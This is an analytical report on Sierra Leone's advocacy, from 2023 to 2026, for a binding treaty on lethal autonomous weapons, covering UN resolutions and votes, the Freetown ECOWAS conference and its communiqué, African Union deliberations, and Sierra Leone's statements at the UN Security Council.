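# Sierra Leone's position on a binding treaty for lethal autonomous weapons

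## The UN debate on autonomous weapons and Sierra Leone's part in it up to December 2023

Autonomous weapons systems select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. UN diplomats usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have argued about them at the United Nations since 2013, mostly over whether a new treaty should ban some of these weapons and restrict the others. Sierra Leone, which came out of an eleven-year civil war in 2002, wants such a treaty. In October 2023 it co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, and six months later it hosted a conference of West African governments in its capital, Freetown.

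### What a treaty would add

Armies already have to follow international humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of war. Attackers must tell fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians. States wrote most of these rules long before software could choose a target, so the rules do not specifically address autonomy, but a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still obey them. Each state's own lawyers are largely responsible for judging whether a particular weapon can be used within the rules.

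A legally binding instrument, either a free-standing treaty or a new protocol to an existing one, would settle part of that question in advance and in the same way for every state that joined. In October 2023, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, urged UN delegates to negotiate "clear and specific red lines" on which autonomous weapons to prohibit and how to restrict the rest. The *First Committee Monitor* (2023), a newsletter of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), carried the appeal.

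Diplomats call this two-part design "prohibitions and regulations". Kiribati suggested that the ban might cover unpredictable weapons and any system designed or intended to target people. Regulations would cover the weapons that remained legal, and might limit how long and over how wide an area they may operate, or require an operator who can switch them off.

The underlying aim is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real command over decisions to use force. States have not agreed on the wording. In one week that October, WILPF reported, Haiti asked for "significant human control", Equatorial Guinea for "a sufficient degree of human control and discernment", and Palestine for a complete ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. These may amount to much the same thing, but treaty negotiators would have to choose one wording.

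A treaty binds only the states that join it. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of government positions, named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States had also rejected treaty talks more firmly than any other power.

### Geneva and New York

Since 2014, governments have debated autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that meet in Geneva. Its protocols deal with particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Sierra Leone has been a party since 2004. In 2016 the parties agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. By the end of 2019 the talks had produced eleven guiding principles but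 no binding rules.

Defenders of consensus include Russia, whose delegate pointed out in November 2023 that all the key states developing the technology take part in the Group. Anything the Group agreed would therefore have their consent, unlike a treaty negotiated without them. But consensus also lets those states delay an agreement indefinitely.

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly in New York, and a majority decides. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee, where every member also sits. States outside the CCW can speak there, as Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu did on autonomous weapons in October 2023. An Assembly resolution cannot oblige any state to give up a weapon, but the Assembly can vote to open treaty negotiations even if some states refuse to take part, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

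Sierra Leone first took part in the debate alongside its neighbours, and later in its own name. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries that had called for a ban by 2020. Eight were African, including Ghana, but Sierra Leone was not on the list. However, the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Sierra Leone belongs, had called several times since 2018 for a binding instrument of prohibitions and regulations, and Benin had asked for negotiations "at the earliest" on behalf of a group of African states. By 2023 Sierra Leone had gone further, joining Argentina and other states in proposing a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, also built from prohibitions and regulations. This proposal was another joint text, but it is better evidence of Sierra Leone's position on a treaty than any vote it cast in New York that year.

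In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. On 5 October he repeated the call for new rules in a joint appeal with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger. Guterres has no power to start negotiations himself, and no state had accepted his 2026 target as a deadline.

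### Is existing law enough?

According to the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be updated". Russia opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium. It also made the humanitarian argument that an autonomous weapon can do a task better than a human operator and make fewer errors, and said the draft resolution therefore dwelt too much on the risks.

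The United States objected more mildly, saying that "the time is not right" for treaty negotiations. In March 2023 it had submitted draft articles to the Geneva group with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles set out how existing law applies to these weapons and what states should do to comply. The United States believed that governments have to finish this work before they can responsibly negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could accept nearly all of this as preparation, but not an open-ended wait in a forum where any participant can prolong it.

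Their replies to the "existing law" argument differ. The ICRC argued on legal grounds that it was hard to picture a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against a person would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This argument is persuasive for weapons aimed at people but much weaker for systems such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which is one reason the proposals regulate some systems instead of banning them all.

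Others worry that accountability is harder to assign when a machine selects the targets. In a 2024 interview with IPS News on Africa and autonomous weapons, a supporter of the Secretary-General's call compared these weapons with the atomic bombs of 1945. The bombs caused enormous carnage, but it was easy to say who was accountable because people had selected the targets. Russia's point about error rates does not address this concern, since someone must answer for even a rare mistake.

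Egypt's delegate made a different argument, that even if an algorithm can work out what is legal, it can never determine what is ethical and must not have full control over decisions to kill. The United Nations press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) led with the remark. If Egypt is right, neither better software nor perfect compliance with the law would resolve its objection. Russia had already rejected the premise, saying it saw no reason to treat the principles of humanity or the demands of public conscience as the sole and absolute ground for banning a type of weapon. More technical evidence is unlikely to reconcile the two positions.

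### Resolution 78/241

Austria submitted the draft, numbered A/C.1/78/L.56, on 11 October 2023. The final text, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), opens by affirming that international law applies to these weapons, and it names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. So the two camps agreed that existing law applies, and were arguing about whether it suffices. (Russia still abstained on that paragraph, probably because of the reference to human rights law, which it disliked elsewhere in the draft.)

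The Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, but the practical steps it took were modest. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, invite those of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and write a substantive report for the following year's session. It also put the subject on that session's agenda. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came out in July 2024 and summarized what governments had sent in.

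The Assembly did not open negotiations, set a date for them or endorse the 2026 target, so a vote for the resolution was not a vote for any of these. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, welcomed the resolution as a step forward but conceded that it did not go as far as calling for negotiations.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 (Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia) | 8 | For |
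| General Assembly plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 (Belarus, India, Mali, Russia) | 11 | No vote |

Not all of the 164 states that voted yes supported a treaty. The United States opposed treaty negotiations but voted yes because it thought the report might help the Geneva group. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye abstained in both votes, and Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that these four and India have invested heavily in military uses of artificial intelligence.

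In the First Committee, Sierra Leone voted for each of the eleven paragraphs that delegations had asked to vote on separately, and then for the whole draft. One of those paragraphs acknowledged regional meetings on autonomous weapons, and Sierra Leone would soon host such a meeting.

West Africa was less united. Of the fifteen states then in the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), including Sierra Leone, eleven voted for the draft in Committee, and the Gambia later told the Secretariat that it had meant to vote for it too. Benin cast no vote. Mali and Niger were two of the five states that voted against. In southern Africa, South Africa, Namibia and Lesotho supported the draft as a whole but abstained on the paragraph that asked for the report.

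In the plenary vote seven weeks later, the official roll call in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows a blank beside Sierra Leone. This means it cast no vote, since a delegation has to register an abstention. The Spanish verbatim record, the United Nations' *50ª sesión plenaria* (2023), also does not list Sierra Leone among the states that voted on separate paragraphs just before. Absence from the hall is a likelier explanation than a change of mind. Twenty-six members cast no vote that day, including Liberia, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. Four other sponsors of the resolution, Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize and Fiji, also cast no vote, but they had all signed on late. Sierra Leone was the only original sponsor that did not vote on the final text, and it should not be counted among the 152 votes in favour.

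### Bio's claim of a "pivotal role"

President Julius Maada Bio gave the *Keynote Address* (2024) at the Freetown conference on 17 April 2024. The journalist Chernor Alimamy Kamara reported him as saying that Sierra Leone had "played a pivotal role in drafting" the resolution.

After a first consultation in Geneva on 20 September 2023, and before Austria tabled the draft resolution, Stop Killer Robots named ten states that had already agreed to co-sponsor it: Belgium, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Sierra Leone was the only African state in the group. The draft's title page listed 27 sponsors, and the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the library entry for the draft, lists Cabo Verde as the only other African sponsor. Sixteen more states, none of them African, joined later, so the 43 sponsors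 included two of Africa's 54 UN members. Sierra Leone was again an original sponsor of the follow-up draft in 2024, which became resolution 79/62.

The list of sponsors shows which states supported the text, but not who drafted it or persuaded hesitant governments. Sierra Leone may well have had a hand in the wording, since states that join this early often see drafts and comment on them. But the UN's records list Austria as the state that submitted the text, and the campaign's own briefing (Stop Killer Robots, 2023) also lists Austria as tabling it and Sierra Leone as one of the supporters. This evidence supports describing Sierra Leone as an "early and prominent co-sponsor", but describing it as "pivotal" would require an account of the drafting from someone who was present, preferably someone other than Sierra Leone's president.

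Sierra Leone's statements that month do not support the larger claim. Its delegation addressed the First Committee's general debate on 9 October, two days before Austria submitted the draft resolution. Explosive Weapons Monitor's country profile, *Sierra Leone*, quotes the speech on bombing and shelling in towns, which the delegation called "a grave danger for the protection of civilians". WILPF's newsletter also reports its remarks on the nuclear ban treaty, cyber norms and warfighting in outer space. The newsletter's chapter on autonomous weapons covers the same week and names more than a dozen speakers, but it mentions Sierra Leone only as a co-sponsor. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, who wrote the chapter, had good reason to include a supportive speech from a co-sponsor. Most likely the delegation did not raise autonomous weapons that day, or mentioned them only in passing.

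## The Freetown conference of April 2024, its follow-up and African Union positions

Sierra Leone said far more in its own name on 17 and 18 April 2024, when it hosted officials from across West Africa at the Bintumani Conference Centre in Freetown. President Bio called the meeting the first African regional gathering on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots described it similarly in *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago had already hosted similar conferences.

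To steer the outcome, the organisers chose West Africa's path towards treaty negotiations as the theme, so delegates came to discuss how to get a treaty more than whether they wanted one.

### Organisers and guests

Sierra Leone's mission to the UN in Geneva led the preparations under its ambassador, Lansana Gberie. Ighobor (2024), in *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, interviewed Gberie as the chief organiser. Gberie made the comparison with the atomic bombs of 1945. The mission's partner in Sierra Leone was the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society group. On 4 April the mission briefed the Geneva ambassadors of the other ECOWAS states, according to The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024). That gave their governments less than two weeks' notice of the details.

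Gberie had a practical reason to bring the subject to Freetown. Some ECOWAS states have never joined the CCW, and some had taken no part in the global discussions. He told Ighobor that the conference brought these countries into the discussions.

The list of participants is harder to establish. ThisDay SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024) describes them as ECOWAS foreign ministers, security experts and specialists in artificial intelligence. But *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region* (Conteh, 2024) names only two foreign ministers among the speakers, Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone and Mamadou Tangara of the Gambia. The final communiqué has no signatures or list of states, so it can't be used to check whether Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which had announced in January that they were leaving ECOWAS, sent anyone.

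Several outsiders helped frame the discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, sent a video message repeating the Secretary-General's 2026 target. Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, told delegates that weapons able to attack from the air without human control were already in use. Richard Moyes, who runs the disarmament group Article 36, spoke on an expert panel about combining prohibitions with regulations, according to the group's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*. The communiqué also combines the two, but this is weak evidence that campaigners wrote it, because African diplomats had asked for the same combination in 2021.

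### The case Bio made

Much of Bio's keynote repeated concerns familiar from the UN about machines making life-and-death decisions, uncertain accountability and a new arms race. He also spoke of Sierra Leone's own war and the long rebuilding afterwards. Gberie added that Bio had been among the first peacekeepers sent to Liberia in the early 1990s.

Bio's remarks on proliferation were more distinctively West African than the rest of the speech. He called the ease of copying and transferring autonomous weapons "alarming", and warned that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against legitimate governments and already fragile societies. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), a briefing from a think tank in Addis Ababa, lends this some support by noting that the West African branch of Islamic State has deployed armed drones.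 A drone with a human pilot is not an autonomous weapon, but the example shows that airborne weapons reach such groups.

A treaty would help with this only indirectly, because armed groups do not sign treaties. It would have to work through states agreeing not to make certain weapons, or not to sell them on. If the main producers did not join, much of the supply would remain.

Gberie raised a version of this problem in the interview and replied that international law allows accountability to be determined "whether states are parties or not". That is too strong a claim about treaties, although a rule that enough states accept can eventually become customary law and bind states outside the treaty. His more modest point, that a majority's support carries moral and practical weight, is easier to defend.

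The two men also had somewhat different concerns. In the interview, Gberie worried mainly about the large military powers, which he described as averse to casualties of their own and attracted to weapons that avoid them. He argued that autonomous weapons would let highly militarised countries inflict violence with impunity and would divert money from peacebuilding and development. Bio focused more on cheap copies in the hands of rebels. Both could be right, about different weapons, but a treaty would need limits on use to restrain the powers and controls on transfer to keep the weapons from rebels.

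Bio said that Sierra Leone did not oppose technology as such, and pointed to its Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation. He also said that African states should help to shape global norms and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them".

### What the Communiqué contains

The delegates' final text, ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), is about three pages long, most of it preamble. It takes up Bio's fears about copying, trade and armed groups, and connects them to the region's history of conflict, which it says was made worse by "inadequate international regulation of arms traffic and weapons systems". It warns of "digital dehumanization" and of deadly force used without meaningful human control. It calls such control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations". It also expresses fear for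 regional integration, which ECOWAS exists to promote.

From these concerns they drew four commitments:

- to support "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty "to regulate autonomous weapons systems", containing specific prohibitions and regulations;
- to strengthen regional cooperation and advance "common positions" that contribute to the global effort for such an instrument;
- to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society, academia and others;
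- to endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", and to work together on implementing it.

The promise to support treaty negotiations is the strongest of these, and it goes further than resolution 78/241, which asked only for a report. The delegates did not define an autonomous weapon, say what meaningful human control requires, or name any weapon that a treaty should ban.

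The ECOWAS representatives also set no deadline. Bio had opened the conference by describing it as a response to the Secretary-General's call for negotiations to finish by 2026, but they noted that call in their preamble without mentioning the year.

The governments also did not choose a forum. Nakamitsu had urged them to engage with the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. In its account of the conference, Article 36 expected the deadlock in Geneva to continue and preferred the General Assembly. The communiqué is compatible with either view. Sierra Leone had already backed a more specific proposal in Geneva, for a new CCW protocol, so the vagueness probably reflects what a group of governments, some of them new to the subject, could agree on in two days.

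### "Regulate" or "prohibit"

In June, Gberie told Ighobor that the communiqué affirmed the region's support for negotiating an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control". The delegates had instead used the word "regulate", with prohibitions as one part of the regulation, and they did not say that a lack of meaningful human control would be the test for a ban.

The summary is defensible as shorthand, since the delegates described meaningful human control as critical and noted the Secretary-General's proposal, which includes a similar ban. But noting a proposal is weaker than adopting it, and Gberie's definition of autonomous weapons takes the summary further from the delegates' position. Earlier in the interview, he had described these weapons as designed to select and engage targets "without any meaningful human intervention". If all autonomous weapons lack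 meaningful human involvement by definition, a ban on those without meaningful human control is close to a ban on all of them, and leaves little for the regulations that the delegates also endorsed to cover.

Gberie was speaking to a magazine, so his wording should not be read as strictly as treaty language. His sentence is still evidence of how he, as Sierra Leone's ambassador, understood the goal. The communiqué is better evidence of what the others accepted.

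### How much the text binds ECOWAS

Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a notice from WILPF's disarmament programme, describes the communiqué as adopted by ECOWAS. Conteh reported that Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister, Francess Piagie Alghali, similarly presented it as a comprehensive account of ECOWAS's position. But the communiqué's opening words attribute it only to "We, representatives of ECOWAS Member States".

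ECOWAS makes binding decisions through its heads of state, who meet as the Authority, and its Council of Ministers. In 2025, for example, the Council adopted a directive on public accounting that member states must write into national law by the end of 2029. The Freetown text has no comparable legal form, so a government that ignored it would break a political promise but not a law.

The wording on a common position is also ambiguous. The delegates endorsed a process of working towards one, "as articulated in the communiqué", which could mean that the communiqué is already the position or that it only describes how to reach one. Alghali's description matches the first reading, but the second fits the words better, since nobody needs to work towards something that already exists. On either reading, Sierra Leone can fairly cite the communiqué as a joint West African call for a treaty, so long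 as it does not present it as a decision of the ECOWAS Authority.

### Earlier African positions

African governments had jointly asked for a treaty before the Freetown conference. The ECOWAS representatives recalled that in Geneva in 2021 the African Group, which speaks for the continent's states, had called for a new binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control. They were probably referring to the statement that Namibia delivered for the Group on 3 December, which appears in the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). The Freetown delegates' main demand was in substance the same, but their conference added the regional argument about proliferation and promises about future work.

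The same list shows that Sierra Leone was active before it became a host or a sponsor. Throughout the 2021 sessions it belonged to a cross-regional group that included Argentina, Costa Rica, Palestine and the Philippines. On 2 and 3 December, Sierra Leone's delegate spoke for the group, which by then had eleven members.

The delegates also cited Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), in which the African Union's human rights body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, dealt with artificial intelligence and robotics in general. The commission asked states to keep all technologies with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and to codify that norm "as a human rights principle". It did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It addressed the subject most directly by quoting its own 2015 General Comment on the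 right to life, which holds that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. It also quoted a 2018 African Group statement that called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for people to give up control to machines. The resolution strongly supports Sierra Leone's position on moral grounds, but it leaves open whether the remedy should be a weapons treaty, a human rights rule or a law on artificial intelligence.

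Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, the African Union (AU) director of conflict management, brought more concrete ideas to Freetown. He spoke on behalf of the AU commissioner for peace and security, according to the title page of Bah (2024), *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah*, and the extracts the AU published. He proposed including autonomous weapons in "the ECOWAS Convention", presumably the region's 2006 treaty on small arms. He also wanted a comprehensive continental position, and suggested that Sierra Leone use its seats on the UN Security Council and the AU Peace and Security Council to push for regional, continental and global rules.

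The idea of using the convention deserved more attention than it got. West African states already had this binding arms treaty and could have amended it to address transfers within the region without waiting for Russia or the United States. The delegates did not take up the idea, and their text contains no commitment to change regional or national law.

### The AU Peace and Security Council turns to artificial intelligence

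The African Union Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on artificial intelligence on 13 June 2024, eight weeks after the Freetown conference. The resulting *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* does not mention autonomous weapons or the conference. The Council returned to artificial intelligence in March 2025, in a meeting that Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* summarises, and again in *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*.

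| Meeting | Main requests bearing on military AI | Treaty on autonomous weapons? | Sierra Leone on the Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | A common African position on the humanitarian law governing AI in armed conflict; frameworks for "responsible integration" of AI in military operations | No request | Yes |
| 20 March 2025 | An African Charter on AI with a section on peaceful use; awareness of misuse by armed groups | None in Amani Africa's summary | Yes, if it served its normal term |
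| 16 April 2026 | AI governance frameworks or a charter, in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control" | No request | Unconfirmed |

Gberie confirmed the seat in his June 2024 interview. Sierra Leone's two-year term began that April and was due to end in March 2026, shortly before the third meeting. The communiqué from that meeting does not list the members.

None of this contradicts the Freetown text. Governments can want both an African charter on AI and a global weapons treaty, and they have usually left disarmament to the African Group's diplomats in Geneva and New York, who made further statements in 2026. The emphasis is different, though, because in 2024 the Council asked for help in applying existing humanitarian law and in bringing AI into armed forces responsibly, which a government opposed to a treaty could easily accept. Sierra Leone may have argued for more, but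 a communiqué issued in the Council's name does not record what each member said.

In March 2025, the Chairperson of the AU Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, warned that unchecked AI would amplify existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and "even autonomous weapons" (*Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf*, 2025). He recommended strong regulation of AI but did not call for a weapons treaty.

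By April 2026 the Council had moved somewhat closer to Sierra Leone's vocabulary, referring to meaningful human control and expressing concern about "the potential weaponization of AI". It was still asking the AU Commission to finish the common African position on AI and security that it had first requested in 2024. It did not mention the separate position on humanitarian law, where Bah's continental view on autonomous weapons was most likely to appear. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcomed the Council's more sober tone but suggested that it consider lethal autonomous weapons more fully, noting that drones had become weapons of choice in several African conflicts.

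### What ECOWAS did next

Bio was well placed to turn the Freetown promises into ECOWAS policy. He chaired the ECOWAS Authority in 2025 and 2026, including the heads of state's meeting in Abuja on 14 December 2025. ECOWAS's eleven-page *Final Communique* (2025) from that meeting deals at length with terrorism, the recent coup in Guinea-Bissau and the attempted coup in Benin. It also covers the single currency, air fares and biometric identity cards. It does not mention autonomous weapons or the Freetown Communiqué.

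The next summit met in July 2026 at Lungi, Sierra Leone. The leaders endorsed regional instruments on cybersecurity, data protection and digital governance, but allAfrica's *Ecowas Reaffirms Launch of Single Eco Currency in 2027* does not mention autonomous weapons. The press report may omit something that is in the full communiqué, and officials below the heads of state may have reached an agreement. Still, neither summit is on record as adopting the common position that the delegates promised in 2024. Sierra Leone's statement as ECOWAS chair in New York in October 2025 could not substitute for a summit decision.

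The leaders had more immediate emergencies, which may be a sufficient explanation. Sierra Leone will have another opportunity because the heads of state at Abuja allocated it the post of commissioner for political affairs, peace and security for 2026–2030. Musah held this post when he spoke at Freetown, and its holder could bring a draft position to ministers.

Any such position would now cover fewer countries. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. Mali and Niger had opposed the 2023 resolution, and none of the twelve remaining members is recorded as opposing it, which should make agreement easier. But ECOWAS also lost three states in the Sahel, where the insurgencies that worried Bio and the delegates are among the worst in the region. By December 2025 ECOWAS leaders were admitting the three to the bloc's anti-money-laundering body as non-members. In July 2026 ECOWAS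 was still negotiating its future relations with them, and extended its chief negotiator's mandate to December 2026. allAfrica's account of those talks does not mention autonomous weapons.

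## Statements and votes in New York during the Security Council term, 2024–2025

In Freetown, Bah had suggested that Sierra Leone use its seat on the UN Security Council to push for rules on autonomous weapons. The country held the seat throughout 2024 and 2025, and its delegates spoke at Council meetings on artificial intelligence in December 2024 and September 2025. Both speakers called autonomous weapons a danger, but neither asked for a treaty. Sierra Leone kept that request for the General Assembly, where it sponsored two more resolutions on the subject.

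### The Council's meetings on artificial intelligence

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, six months before Sierra Leone joined, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired another on 19 December 2024.

The Council's African members often give a joint statement with Guyana as the A3 Plus. That day Algeria, Guyana and Sierra Leone spoke separately, according to the Council's verbatim record, so Ambassador Michael Imran Kanu's statement can be read as Sierra Leone's own position.

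Kanu talked mostly about what AI could do for peace. He described software that detects rising tension from troop movements and trade disruptions, helps mediators find common ground, and helps peacekeepers decide where to deploy. Only the last of his four main points concerned weapons. He said military uses of AI, "especially autonomous weapons", raised profound concerns about accountability, unintended escalation and compliance with the law, and he wanted "clear international standards that prioritize human oversight". Standards can be voluntary, so this fell short of a call for a treaty. Kanu did not mention the Freetown conference or resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons, which Sierra Leone had sponsored and the General Assembly had adopted 17 days earlier.

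He relied instead on the AU Peace and Security Council's June 2024 communiqué, which opponents of a treaty could accept as easily as supporters could.

Kanu asked for less than Algeria did, and for about as much as Guyana. Algeria's ambassador was blunter, demanding a "binding framework" against military uses of AI that violate international law, and wanted it "not tomorrow, not next year, but now". This framework would not necessarily have banned any weapon, because it covered only uses that are already illegal. Guyana described weapons that select their targets without further human authorization and asked for "appropriate global regulations".

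Foreign Minister Timothy Kabba spoke for Sierra Leone at the next meeting, on 24 September 2025. South Korea's president chaired the debate, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the signature event of the country's month in the Council presidency. Kabba began by saying that Africans had suffered from earlier inventions, such as the ships that carried them into slavery and the gunpowder that later killed them, and that this made the subject "quite visceral".

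He also warned about generative AI, which produces text and images, being "embedded in lethal autonomous weapons", nuclear command systems and other military applications. He said that without enough human agency, these uses threatened peace and security. The emphasis on generative AI is odd, because an autonomous weapon can fire at a particular radar signature without it.

In the second of his four recommendations, according to the United Nations automatic transcript, Kabba asked for global norms to hold states and armed groups accountable, including an "outright prohibition" on using generative AI tools against civilians and civilian infrastructure. The law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and his proposed ban would not affect an autonomous weapon aimed at soldiers. He also wanted people to retain agency in military uses of AI. His fourth recommendation was a worldwide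 survey of how armed forces use AI, since there was little data on it.

Other speakers were more direct about autonomy. Pakistan's defence minister called for a prohibition on applications without meaningful human control, and Panama rejected autonomous systems that make lethal decisions without effective human intervention. Even China, which had abstained on the 2023 resolution, spoke of preventing the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, so Kabba could evidently have said more without breaking convention.

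He may have seen little point in asking the Council for a treaty. The Council does not negotiate treaties of this kind, and two of its veto-holding members, Russia and the United States, opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia had told the December meeting that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI at all. Sierra Leone could reasonably save its request for the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

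### Small arms came first

Sierra Leone's own initiatives in the Council are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches at other countries' events. In April 2025, it convened an Arria-formula meeting (an informal session that any Council member can call) on small arms and the management of weapons under UN sanctions. Algeria, Guyana and Somalia co-sponsored the meeting. For its Council presidency in November 2025, Sierra Leone planned a high-level debate on the Secretary-General's annual report on small arms.

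Fawundu (2025), a senior official in the foreign ministry, explained the choice to the General Assembly's First Committee that October. He said that as a "post-conflict nation" Sierra Leone knew how weapons fuel wars when they are badly managed or illegally traded, and that its work in the Council reflected the "grave threat" from small arms.

Sierra Leone had also presided over the Council in August 2024, when it joined Slovenia and Switzerland in calling for action on the Secretary-General's *New Agenda for Peace*. When Kanu recalled this initiative in December, he connected it to peacebuilding and did not mention the *New Agenda*'s call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

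These priorities make sense for Sierra Leone. Rifles and ammunition are already killing people in West Africa, and the Council can respond with arms embargoes and sanctions. Elected members get few chances to set the Council's agenda, and Sierra Leone used two of them on small arms. Its support for a treaty on autonomous weapons looks sincere, but the treaty was a lower priority at the Council.

### Resolution 79/62

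In the General Assembly, Sierra Leone remained one of the few African governments that sponsored texts on autonomous weapons. The United Nations library entry for draft L.77, dated 18 October 2024, lists 16 sponsors, and Sierra Leone is the only African state among them. Twelve more states signed on later, of which only Malawi was African. Cabo Verde, the other African sponsor in 2023, did not sponsor the 2024 draft.

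The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. India and Mali, which had opposed resolution 78/241 a year earlier, did not vote against this one. The totals do not show how Sierra Leone voted, and sponsors do not always vote, as Sierra Leone's missing vote in 2023 shows.

In resolution 79/62, the General Assembly decided to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the report produced under resolution 78/241. It invited all UN members, observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry. Participants could also consider proposals that the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had not yet discussed in detail.

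The sponsors took care not to create a rival to the Group's talks in Geneva. The text quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs requires the consultations to be held "in full complementarity with" the Group's mandate and in a way that helps to fulfil it. Delegates could exchange views but had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

### The consultations of May 2025

Officials from 96 countries attended the meeting on 12 and 13 May. Kabba, the only government minister on the opening programme, spoke after video messages from the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president and a statement by Costa Rica's ambassador, who chaired the First Committee. That evening Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Costa Rica hosted a reception with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

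*It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* (Acheson, 2025) quotes Kabba as saying, "When weapons are developed without restraint, they are eventually used without restraint." This is too strong as a general claim, since the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War and used none in battle. It works better as a warning about cheap weapons that many armies can buy and whose use few people would notice.

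Kabba's argument about mistakes is more persuasive. He said AI was speeding up warfare while reducing human oversight, particularly in regions where people were already suffering. He said errors by autonomous systems could cause "escalations that no human intended, and no system can control". An error that a commander has no time to correct could start a war that neither side wanted, even if Russia was right in 2023 that these weapons can make fewer errors than people.

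Kabba also called for all UN members to take full part in writing the rules, "regardless of size or technological capability", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on the meeting. He added that "the risks are global and so must be the response".

Twenty-one states instead wanted the work to stay in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva. Australia spoke for the group, which included France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom but no African country. In *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2025), the 21 warned that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that Geneva had the military, technical and legal expertise, and the best chance of an outcome that every state could accept. Countries outside the CCW could already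 attend as observers, and the 21 invited them to join the convention.

Germany signed even though it, like Sierra Leone, had been one of the ten states that agreed early to co-sponsor the 2023 resolution. Supporting UN discussion of these weapons did not commit a government to moving the work to New York.

The 21 had a fair point about expertise, but their offer of observer status answered Kabba less well. Observers can speak but can't take part in decisions, and about a third of UN members are outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted at least two dozen non-parties at the New York meeting, which suggests demand for a forum open to everyone. Sierra Leone was already a CCW party, so Kabba, like Gberie in 2024, was arguing mainly for including other countries.

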